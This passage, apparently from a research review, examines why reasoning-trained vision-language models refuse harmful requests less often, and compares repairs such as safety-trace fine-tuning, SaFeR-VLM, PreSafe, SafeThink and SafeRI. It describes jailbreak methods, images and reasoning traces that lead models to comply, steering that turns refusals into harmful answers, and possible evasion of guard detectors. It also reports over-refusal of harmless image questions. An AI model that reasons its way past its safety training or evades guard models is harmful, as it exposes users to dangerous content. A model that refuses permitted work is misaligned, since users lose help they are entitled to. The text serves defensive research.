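A more direct test is to change how long a model reasons and keep everything else the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), and reported that o1-preview and o1-mini mostly became harder to attack as they reasoned for longer. The result was clearest on tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as ignoring any instructions inside a marked block of text. On these tasks, the attack success rate often fell towards zero.

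More reasoning had mixed effects on responses to harmful requests. On 60 such requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks, the average score of the worst tenth of responses improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But longer reasoning made little difference when a program could keep rewording a request until it worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring. The program often removed the harmful intent from the request, so answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules, but the judge still compared the answer with the original request.

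OpenAI also had 40 people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels were nearly equal, between 15.6 and 16.8. When the researchers reused successful prompts from the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with 80 prompts tested at each. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer reasoning alone weakens refusals, at least in models with OpenAI's safety training. The study's tests with images measured whether a model misidentified an object, so they provide no evidence about refusals.

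Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 open text models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, stopping a trace that reached the limit and prompting the model to continue if it finished early. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

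The traces themselves became less safe. The share of harmful requests with a safe trace fell by 20 to 40 points as the budget grew. Part of this is arithmetic. If every token has at least a small chance p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token among L is:

P(at least one) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A longer trace is therefore riskier to publish, even if the answer is just as safe.

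Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers by six points in Yan and colleagues' tests, but increasing the reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000 made little difference in Wu and colleagues' tests. Together, these results suggest that any effect the trace has on a refusal occurs early. This is an inference from two separate experiments, which used different requests and judges.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests why OpenAI's models gained more from extra reasoning than open models did. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. In its experiments, reasoning strategies greatly improved robustness only if the model was robust enough to begin with. If the same holds for refusals, extra reasoning would help less with harmful photographs than with harmful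 text, because safety training covers photographs less well.

### Images that escape safety training done in text

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, safety training on text hardly changed how a model responded to harmful images. This weakness exists without any reasoning, so it can explain why reasoning models are less safe than their base models only if images reduce the reasoning models' safety more than the base models'.

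Lou and colleagues tested the role of images by replacing each picture with a caption written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table shows attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench. The last column is the reasoning model's rate minus its base model's, in percentage points.

| Base and reasoning model | Base, image → caption | Reasoning model, image → caption | Gap, image → caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Onevision | 66.49% → 48.21% | 79.57% → 65.02% | 13.1 → 16.8 |
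| Kimi-VL, Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.74% → 57.56% | 61.49% → 55.71% | 13.8 → −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-CoT | 38.45% → 58.52% | 72.26% → 60.06% | 33.8 → 1.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MM-Eureka | 59.64% → 48.57% | 60.12% → 50.24% | 0.5 → 1.7 |

Lou and colleagues conclude that models partly recover their defences when they receive only text. Without images, R1-Onevision became safer by 14.55 points, but its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved by 18.28. The gap between them widened slightly, so images cannot be the reason that R1-Onevision is less safe.

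For LLaVA-CoT, the gap almost vanished, but mostly because Llama 3.2 Vision became much less safe with captions. Its attack success rate on JailBreakV rose from 5.71% to 44.29%. The result is therefore weaker support for the opposite view than it appears. Llama 3.2 Vision's refusals may depend on receiving an image, or the captions may have made the requests easier to understand and answer. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because a caption changes the wording of the request as well as its medium. A caption can also leave out a detail or state a danger that the picture only implies.

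Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, raise a related objection to tests that move the harmful content from the text to the image. If the model then complies, the new wording may be responsible. The model may also have misunderstood the request, since abstract harms such as fraud are hard to infer from a picture. They therefore kept the harmful text unchanged and added an image. Even a blank image can make LLaVA-1.5-7B comply more often.

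They examined three models without reasoning training. Inside each, harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three distinct groups, so a model that answered a harmful request was not simply treating it as harmless. Many of the harmful answers also contained a warning about the danger. To measure what the image contributed, they took the average internal state for answered requests, subtracted the average for refused ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction d. The image's effect along that direction is:

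s = ( h(image, text) − h(text) ) · d

A larger s means that the image moved the model further towards complying. It was larger for requests the model answered than for those it refused, and it grew as the researchers removed noise from a harmful picture, making its content easier to see. The direction d should separate the two groups it was built from, but a direction calculated on one dataset also worked on others.

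Wei and colleagues strengthened the case by intervening in both directions. The more of the shift they removed, the more often LLaVA-1.5-7B refused. Pushing the internal state along d turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of refusals into harmful answers. This is the best causal evidence that an image can suppress a refusal even when the model has detected the harm. They did not test reasoning models, so it is unknown whether a long reasoning trace makes the shift larger or smaller.

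### Noticing the harm and complying anyway

A model that writes out its reasoning can find a reason to comply, for example by treating a harmful request as educational. Lou and colleagues call this self-deception, but they support the claim only with selected examples. A model that was going to comply anyway could write the same excuse, so the examples do not show that the excuse caused the answer.

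Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the trace affects refusals. They took 1,946 text requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and had four reasoning models write five traces for each request and five answers from each trace. Answers to the same request varied much less once the trace was fixed, which would not happen if the models had made their decisions before the trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the trace almost completely determined whether it refused.

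This can be true even though Ri and colleagues could usually predict a refusal before any visible thinking began. Many requests led to the same outcome whatever the trace contained, and the trace determined the outcome mainly for the rest.

To find where in a trace the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests whose outcome depended on the trace. They kept the first sentence of a trace and let the model finish it ten times, then kept two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the researchers supplied different first sentences and let the model finish each one 15 times. When the opening described someone else asking about the crime, the model almost always refused. Three other openings treated the question as the model's own problem to solve. Two of them led mostly to compliance,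 with average scores of 0.98 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the third scored only 0.18. Small differences in wording could therefore reverse the outcome, and the framing alone does not explain the results. The same openings had broadly similar effects on another model with the same teacher.

LLaVA-CoT opens every trace with a plan for solving the problem, so it too treats the request as its own task. No one has tested whether this is why it lost so many refusals, but giving the model a different first sentence would be a simple way to check. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decisions more gradually. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety rules in its trace, which may have made it less dependent on how the trace began.

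Later parts of the trace can also affect whether a model refuses. Yan and colleagues identified three habits that appeared in reasoning about both mathematics and harmful requests: looking for confirmation of a first idea, relying on familiar shortcuts, and doing only part of what was asked. When they steered eight models into these habits, the rate of harmful answers was about ten points higher on average than in models told to avoid them.

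They then edited mathematics traces to add or remove the habits while keeping the length similar. Fine-tuning on traces with the habits raised the rate of harmful answers by about 15 points on average, compared with about 2 points for traces without them. In five of the eight models, fine-tuning on traces without the habits made the model safer than before training. These results are further evidence against length as the main cause. There were exceptions, most clearly Mixtral-8x7B, whose rate rose by 29.20 points even with the habits removed.

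These results show that the content of a trace can change a text model's decision, but not that an explicit excuse is necessary. In Yin and colleagues' models, the refusal signal fell sharply at tokens that are the same in every response and contain no argument.

### More chances to notice danger

Reasoning can strengthen refusals by letting a model connect details that it would miss in a quick answer. The gains should then be largest where the danger is easy to overlook. Kimi-VL-Thinking's gain over its base model on SIUO is consistent with this.

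In the caption test, Kimi-VL stayed at 25.00% on SIUO and Kimi-VL-Thinking fell from 35.93% to 29.34%, so its advantage shrank from 10.93 points to 4.34. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore have come from image details that the captions left out. However, SIUO is a small benchmark, and Kimi-VL-Thinking's drop amounts to about a dozen answers.

Noticing a danger helps only if the model has a rule to apply to it. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response: the model must separate instructions from data, a safety rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule correctly to an unfamiliar case. They argue that extra reasoning helps with the last of these. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to ignore instructions hidden in a document, a larger reasoning budget raised its success rate from about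 35% to 75%. For harmful requests, which came with no such rule, the budget made no clear difference.

### The image-tool safety vector

Tian and colleagues found that seven vision-language models gave fewer harmful answers after using an image tool on an unrelated, harmless task. To explain this, they compared the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same harmful requests with and without the earlier tool use. The average difference is what they call the image-tool safety vector:

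v = average of ( h_tool − h_direct )

They also calculated a safety direction u, which points from the average internal state for unsafe responses to the average for safe ones. A request's safety score is S = u · h. If tool use adds v with strength α, the score becomes:

S_tool = S + α (u · v)

If u · v is positive, every score rises and fewer requests fall below the threshold for a harmful answer. Tian and colleagues prove this as a theorem, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way. The theorem implies that the shift should matter mainly for borderline requests, since a request far below the threshold stays below it.

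Their measurements fit the account. After tool use, it was easier to tell from the model's internal state whether its response would be safe. A randomly chosen safe response scored higher than an unsafe one with probability 0.942, compared with 0.850 for direct answers. The safety direction was also nearly the same whatever image the tool had returned, including plain white and random noise, which matches the behavioural result that the image's content hardly mattered.

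They then added or subtracted safety directions while the model was answering. They calculated one direction from direct answers and another from answers after tool use. Each row has its own baseline because results varied between runs.

| Situation | Change to the internal state | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Add the direct-answer direction | 36.6% → 23.8% |
| After tool use | Subtract the direct-answer direction | 24.8% → 31.7% |
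| After tool use | Add the direct-answer direction | 19.8% → 11.9% |
| Direct answer | Add the tool-use direction | 36.6% → 34.5% |
| After tool use | Subtract the tool-use direction | 21.0% → 26.4% |

The first row shows that moving the internal state can make the model about as safe as tool use does, but not that tool use works this way. The fourth row comes closest to testing that, and there the direction taken from the tool-use condition had almost no effect on direct answers. Tian and colleagues also did not inject v itself, the difference that tool use makes. They interpret the mixed results as a sign that tool use changes how the model's internal state responds to such directions, and describe the interventions as partial support for their account, not complete proof of cause.

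They also acknowledge that the interventions cover one 8-billion-parameter model and that the study relies on 202 questions and one main judge. Pushing too far along a safety direction can also stop helping. The 5.4-point change in the last row amounts to about 11 of the 202 answers.

Wei and colleagues found that an image attached to a harmful request moves a model towards complying, while Tian and colleagues found that an earlier exchange with an image tool moves it towards refusing. Both effects might occur when a model crops a harmful photograph while it reasons. Neither experiment included that case, so it is unknown which effect would be stronger.

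### The evidence for each cause

| Candidate cause | Causal evidence | Correlations or uncontrolled comparisons | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning damages refusals | Reasoning data raised the rate of harmful answers and copying data did not | Changes in shared neurons track the loss of safety | Text only for the causal tests |
| Imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning | None | Larger losses in most vision-language models that imitated traces, no clear pattern in text models | Both |
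| Long traces dilute the refusal signal | Mostly against: changing the length left refusals flat in open models, though cutting traces short helped in some | Refusal signal collapses at the end of the trace | Text only |
| Images escape safety training done in text | Adding or removing the image's internal effect changed refusals | Caption test, which also changes the wording | Vision-language models, with causal tests only on models without reasoning training |
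| The model reasons its way into complying | Changing the first sentence or the reasoning habits changed the outcome | Selected examples of self-deception | Text only for the causal tests |
| Reasoning gives more chances to notice danger | Longer reasoning made some attacks on OpenAI's models less successful | Kimi-VL-Thinking's gain on SIUO | Text only for the causal tests |
| Using an image tool shifts the internal state towards refusal | Partial: safety directions changed refusals, but the tool-use direction barely affected direct answers | Safe and unsafe responses are easier to separate after tool use | One vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B |

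## Restoring refusals while keeping the reasoning

The simplest way to keep reasoning from weakening refusals is to stop the model from reasoning. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tried this by forcing open vision-language reasoning models to leave the reasoning section empty. The average attack success rate fell from 44.01% to 31.09%, but average accuracy on MathVista also fell, from 63.51% to 54.41%. Chen and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from switching off the reasoning trace in text models, so the trace is probably not the only problem when a request includes an image.

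Other repairs keep the trace. They change the training data, the reward, when the model decides whether to refuse, or the trace itself as the model writes it.

### Adding safety traces to the training data

Projects that train models on reasoning traces often leave refusals out of the data. Lou and colleagues put them back, with reasons, in a dataset called Think in Safety. They started from VLGuard and SPA-VL, two collections of image safety data with short responses, and added the reasoning in four steps:

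1. They selected questions in 12 categories of harm, about 200 in each, along with 977 harmless examples. Some images appear with both a safe and an unsafe question.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a detailed caption for each image.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received the caption, the question, the original response and written safety rules for the category. It wrote a trace that works out what the user wants and applies the rules.
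4. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators discarded traces that did not match the response, for example because only one of them refused. They also changed mentions of the caption to mentions of the image.

The paper gives a total of 4,394 examples, but its categories add up to 3,417. The difference is 977, the number of harmless examples, so the total may count them twice. A text model wrote the traces without receiving the pictures, as with R1-Onevision's original training data. The traces can teach a student model how to apply safety rules, but not how to spot a danger missing from the caption.

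Lou and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT on this data with a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) on a single GPU. They also trained versions on the same answers without the traces. Lower scores are safer in the first three columns, and higher scores are safer in the last two.

| Model and training | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
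| R1-Onevision, before | 72.20% | 79.57% | 32.14% | 17.31% | 48.94% |
| Answers only | 20.80% | 16.37% | 0.00% | 63.47% | 63.92% |
| Traces and answers | 15.80% | 21.79% | 0.00% | 71.26% | 66.31% |
| LLaVA-CoT, before | 84.80% | 72.26% | 33.57% | 26.95% | 51.67% |
| Answers only | 28.60% | 6.67% | 2.14% | 67.66% | 53.96% |
| Traces and answers | 12.20% | 8.87% | 0.00% | 74.85% | 59.17% |

Most of the improvement came from the answers rather than the reasoning traces. The traces added about seven or eight points on SIUO, where the danger comes from the image and question together. On MM-SafetyBench, the traces made both models slightly less safe. Lou and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that led the model to treat some harmful requests as neutral. Without traces, the models often gave only a one-line apology. None of these benchmarks measures mathematics or ordinary perception, so the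 scores don't show how much general ability the models kept.

The remaining failures are hard to catch by reading traces. After training, R1-Onevision gave harmful answers to 15.8% of FigStep requests, and nearly all of those answers (15.6% of requests) followed a safe trace. Before training, most of its harmful answers followed a harmful trace.

A much shorter reason may also help. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECOT*, trained four vision-language models on 2,030 harmful requests mixed with an equal number of ordinary image tasks. One version of each model learned bare refusals. A second learned to give a stock sentence naming the category of harm before it refused. A third learned reasons that Llama 3.2 Vision 11B had written for the specific image and question, with the category supplied in the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on MSSBench:

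| Training | Unsafe situations refused | Safe situations answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.29% | 98.70% |
| Bare refusals | 99.73% | 0.25% |
| Stock reason, then refusal | 51.72% | 67.00% |
| Reason for this image, then refusal | 66.34% | 74.46% |

The model trained on bare refusals declined almost everything on MSSBench. But on test questions from the same sources as its training data, it refused every harmful request and handled 98.37% of the ordinary tasks correctly. Those ordinary tasks, such as describing a picture, look nothing like harmful requests, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed the excessive refusals.

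The reasons helped, but how much is uncertain. A language model judged the responses in the table. When Ma, Zhou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases instead, the model trained on specific reasons refused 35.00% of unsafe situations and answered 90.70% of safe ones.

In a test with stock reasons, SafeCoT also reduced the number of harmful training examples from 2,030 to 100. The share of safe situations answered rose from 67.00% to 91.22%, while the share of unsafe ones refused fell from 51.72% to 46.18%. A small safety set may therefore avoid much of the over-refusal, although the phrase search showed a much larger drop in correct refusals, from 60.67% to 31.30%. None of the four models had long reasoning traces to preserve, so SafeCoT is better evidence about what safety data should contain than about how to keep a reasoning model's abilities.

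Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, that training on refusals often made models less helpful, while training on safety data with reasoning made them similarly safe and preserved more of their general ability. Their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall trustworthiness score from 48.45 to 69.66. However, they also replaced its image encoder with a more robust one, so the reasoning data may account for only part of the gain.

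### Rewarding safe reasoning

The usual accuracy reward gives a refusal nothing. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SaFeR-VLM*, used a reward that a refusal can earn. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on 10,000 safety questions, for which the model wrote five responses each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled each response safe or unsafe and scored the trace and the answer from 1 to 10. If a response was unsafe, or its trace scored 3 or less, the model had to explain what was wrong and write a corrected version, which the reward model then scored instead. The total reward is:

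R = r + a + λ · f

Here r is the score for the trace, a is the score for the answer, f checks the format, and λ is a weight. Both scores combine logic, use of evidence, grounding in the image, factual accuracy and awareness of safety. The penalty for a missing or vague reference to the image is two to four points. An invented detail caps both scores at 4, and a contradiction caps the trace at 3 and the answer at 4. The reward therefore also discourages misreadings that an accuracy reward can leave unpenalized.

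The training formula covers only the explanation and correction that follow an unsafe first response, so it does not penalize the response itself. This part of the method teaches the model to recover from an unsafe response but does not directly make that response less likely.

Yi and colleagues added the parts one at a time for the 3-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over six safety benchmarks, and only fully safe responses count towards the safety score.

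| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.81 | 48.25 |
| Reward for the answer | 58.56 | 71.21 |
| Reward for the trace | 57.66 | 71.40 |
| Both rewards | 63.83 | 75.16 |
| Both rewards, with explanation and correction | 70.15 | 78.97 |

Rewarding the trace as well as the answer raised safety by about five points, and the correction step added another six. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 49.26 to 81.91, and its helpfulness score from 73.29 to 84.45.

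Two of the six benchmarks come from the same collections as the training questions, which probably raises the averages. But the 7B model also improved on tests from other sources, from 35.63 to 62.73 on SIUO and from 10.46 to 56.94 on MSSBench. The helpfulness scores come from safety benchmarks, so they do not show whether the model kept its mathematical ability.

This method needs more hardware than fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues used eight large GPUs, two of them only to run the reward model. They started from Qwen2.5-VL rather than a reasoning model that had already become less safe, so they showed more about how to train reasoning and safety together than about how to repair a finished model.

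### Deciding before the trace begins

Because their text models were safer with the trace off, Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models to make the safety decision before writing a trace. Their method, PreSafe (March 2026), can use the same model with its trace off as the teacher:

1. They record whether the teacher refuses each of a set of requests, and train a small text classifier to predict its decisions.
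2. The classifier gives each request in a larger set a probability of refusal, p′.
3. A temporary component reads the reasoning model's internal state just before the trace would begin and produces its own probability, p.
4. Training adjusts the reasoning model to bring p closer to p′. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

The quantity that training minimises is:

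L = L_task + λ · L_align

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, L_align measures the mismatch between p and p′, and λ sets the weight of L_align. Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the temporary component after training, so the finished model takes no extra time to answer.

PreSafe lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 26.0–67.0%, depending on the model, to 2.9–7.1%. Requests from WildJailbreak, a harder set of disguised requests, still succeeded 14.0–24.8% of the time. The early decision signal mattered most on this set, where one DeepSeek model had an attack success rate of 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, compared with 18.8% after the full method. The two models tested on mathematics and science kept roughly their original scores.

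PreSafe's effect on over-refusal was mixed. On 500 ordinary requests, the refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell from 16.8% to 10.4% for Qwen3-4B. Models trained with R2D, an earlier method that teaches models to reason about safety, refused 37.2% to 71.8% of the same requests.

These were all text models. Deciding whether to refuse before the reasoning trace could work well for a photograph that obviously shows a weapon. It would work less well for requests like those in SIUO, where the danger may become apparent only through reasoning. Cropping an image could also reveal a dangerous detail after the decision to help.

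### SafeThink: correcting the trace as it begins

SafeThink, which Ghosal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A guard model checks the trace as the reasoning model writes it:

r_t = R_safe(request, z_1 … z_t)

Here z_t is reasoning step t, and r_t is a safety score between −1 and 1. The model continues if the score is at least a threshold τ, which is 0 in the main experiments. Otherwise, a program rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" into the context and has the model sample new versions of the step.

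| Model | Attack success on HADES | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base model) | 19.13% | not compared |
| R1-Onevision | 69.07% | 65.20% |
| R1-Onevision with SafeThink | 5.65% | 65.00% |

Ghosal and colleagues sampled three responses to each request and counted an attack as successful if any of them contained harmful content, in either the reasoning trace or the answer. Even by this strict count, SafeThink made R1-Onevision safer than its base model, so it more than reversed the loss of safety from reasoning training.

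The phrase was necessary to cross the threshold. Ghosal and colleagues also had three models, including R1-Onevision, sample up to 20 versions of a step without the phrase and keep the one with the highest safety score. Even the best of the 20 stayed below the threshold, while two attempts with the phrase were enough to cross it. Changing what the model is likely to write can work when repeated sampling does not. Suppose, for illustration, that each version without the phrase had a 0.1% chance of being safe. Then 20 attempts would find a safe step only about 2% of the time. If the phrase raised that chance to 70%, two attempts would succeed 91% of the time.

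To choose the phrase, Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggest short corrections, then looked for one that made safe steps likely while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. "Wait, think again" did not work, so getting the model to reconsider isn't enough. Starting every trace with "Let's think about safety first" didn't help much either, leaving an average attack success rate of 31.75%, compared with 5.30% for SafeThink. The guard model's selection and a reminder about safety worked well together, but neither was enough alone.

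When Ghosal and colleagues allowed corrections only in the first few steps of the reasoning trace, most of the reduction in attack success appeared within three steps, and often within two. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that a text model's first sentence can determine whether it refuses. It also suggests that reasoning training had not erased these models' ability to refuse. But the corrective phrase is an instruction to consider safety, so the result doesn't show that the models would tend to refuse without a reminder.

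SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that otherwise took roughly 7 to 9 seconds, and it requires running a second model. Raising the threshold to 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's MathVista accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, because the guard model then interrupted more harmless reasoning. At the normal threshold, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses that passed the guard model to be safe, so some harmful responses can still get through.

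### Guard models and a switchable adapter

SafeThink worked about equally well with either guard model, Llama-Guard-3 or Qwen3Guard. Both are text classifiers, so they can judge a photograph only through the words in the request and the trace. If the reasoning model describes a weapon as a toy, the guard model can't check that description against the image. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Lou and colleagues used as a judge, can also read images.

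A guard model can check the request, the trace or the answer. Checking the request is quick, but the guard has to decide before it knows how the model will respond. Checking the answer avoids this, but the system has already spent time generating it, and a user reading along may already have seen something harmful. A guard can check the trace before the model writes the answer, but guard models judged traces less accurately than answers in the TRACE benchmark. After Think in Safety training, R1-Onevision's remaining harmful answers mostly followed safe traces, so a system that checks traces still needs to check answers.

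*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the model instead. Before each token, a small component reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the response is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, a safety adapter switches on at the next token and stays on for eight tokens, or longer if the risk continues. The adapter's training examples contain the start of an unsafe response, a transition such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The loss covers only the transition and the continuation, so the adapter learns to switch to a safe response without learning to write the unsafe beginning.

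They compared this with keeping the same adapter always on and with preference training. XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, so refusing too readily lowers the score.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Safety, five benchmarks | XSTest | General ability, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| Adapter on when needed | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
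| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |
| Preference training | 88.85 | 86.89 | 44.95 |

Switching the adapter on only when needed achieved most of the safety gain with almost no loss of general ability. The gain was small because Qwen3.5-9B was already fairly safe, and it depended on the settings. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8 returned the safety average to 86.54. The always-on adapter did much better on MSSBench (66.12 versus 56.92), so waiting for signs of an unsafe response can miss dangers that depend on the situation in the picture.

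### Deliberative alignment and safe completions

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Lou and colleagues borrowed this idea by giving DeepSeek-R1 safety rules for each category. A model trained this way can apply a rule to an unfamiliar case instead of copying refusals from similar examples. When the input includes an image, the model first has to recognise what in the image the rule applies to.

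OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to give safe completions, which help as much as possible without giving harmful details. The instructions for Think in Safety's traces include a similar option between answering and refusing, for requests such as how to deal with anxiety.

In image tests reported by Yi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini averaged 75.44 for safety and 84.56 for helpfulness, compared with 49.39 and 66.73 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The two models differ in many ways, so safe completions may explain only part of the improvement. Training a model to respond well to a danger is also of limited use when it does not detect the danger, and GPT-5-mini did much worse on dangers it had to infer (50.30 on SIUO and 40.00 on MSSBench) than on openly harmful requests (93.45 on MM-SafetyBench).

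### Over-refusal as the price of a repair

A repair that makes a model more cautious can also stop it from answering harmless questions about images. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (August 2026), Gupta and Chakraborty asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. The instruction raised the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 0% to between 28% and 56%, depending on the benchmark. LLaVA-1.6 was affected less, declining between 3% and 13%.

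The models had not simply stopped using the image. Gupta and Chakraborty measured how much corrupting the picture changed the score of the first word in the response:

V = z_clean − z_corrupt

Here z is the model's score for that word before the score is converted to a probability. V remained substantial when the models refused, so the image was still influencing the response.

They then calculated the difference between the model's internal states when it declined and when it answered, and subtracted it while the model was responding. This is what happened to Qwen3-VL-8B under the cautious instruction:

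| Benchmark | Declined | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 (general questions) | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |

Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models could identify the answer but refused to give it. The VQA-v2 results support this, since most of the recovered answers were correct. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30, about the split expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Some of those refusals may therefore have reflected real uncertainty, although the change to the models' internal state could also have caused errors.

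The instruction in this experiment concerned uncertainty rather than harm, so the figures do not predict how often a safety repair will cause over-refusal. They are still a good reason to also test a repaired model on ordinary pictures. MathVista is a weak test of whether SafeThink causes over-refusal, because few mathematics problems resemble harmful requests. The safe half of MSSBench would be a harder test. In SafeCoT, it revealed over-refusal in a model that seemed to work perfectly on its own test data.

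### Adapted attacks and reasoning with images

Most of these tests used requests that existed before the repair did. Chen and colleagues, for example, used jailbreaks developed on other models. Such tests show whether a repair stops known attacks, but not whether it would stop someone who knew how it worked and designed requests to evade it. This matters most for SafeThink and SafeRI, because each depends on a separate detector that an attacker could try to mislead. The closest test is in SafeRI's supplementary material, where an automated attack revises its requests in response to the model's replies but does not target the detector itself.

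The models in these experiments did not crop, draw on or generate images while they reasoned, and the repairs would need changes to work on models that do. SafeThink's guard would have to inspect each new image as well as the text, and a harmful detail might first appear in a crop made well after the first three steps. Training on safety traces would need examples in which the model finds the danger in a crop and then refuses. SafeRI's detector reads internal states, so it could in principle also check latent tokens, which a text guard model cannot read. Its training examples would have to include those tokens.

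### Choosing a repair

The choice depends first on whether the developer can change the weights, and then on the available data and the acceptable delay.

| What the developer has | Reasonable first choice | Delay when answering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only through an API | A safety prompt, with guard models on the request and answer | The guard models' running time | Prompts alone left most HADES attacks on R1-Onevision successful |
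| Control over generation, no training budget | SafeThink | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds in tests, plus memory for a guard model | Depends on a guard model that may not read images |
| Weights, a few thousand safety examples, one GPU | Fine-tuning on safety traces, as in Think in Safety | None added | Harmful answers can still follow safe traces |
| Weights, several GPUs and a good reward model | SaFeR-VLM | None added | Expensive, and depends on the reward model's judgement |
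| Weights of a model that is already fairly safe | SafeRI | A small check at each token | Sensitive to settings, and needs examples that mark where a response becomes unsafe |
| A text model that is safer with its trace off | PreSafe | None added | Chen and colleagues tested it only on text |

A developer who can control generation but has little safety data could start with SafeThink and collect examples of its failures for later fine-tuning. The training set should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and every refusal should give a reason specific to the image. A developer who needs very fast answers should fine-tune sooner, because the fine-tuned model can run without a second model beside it.
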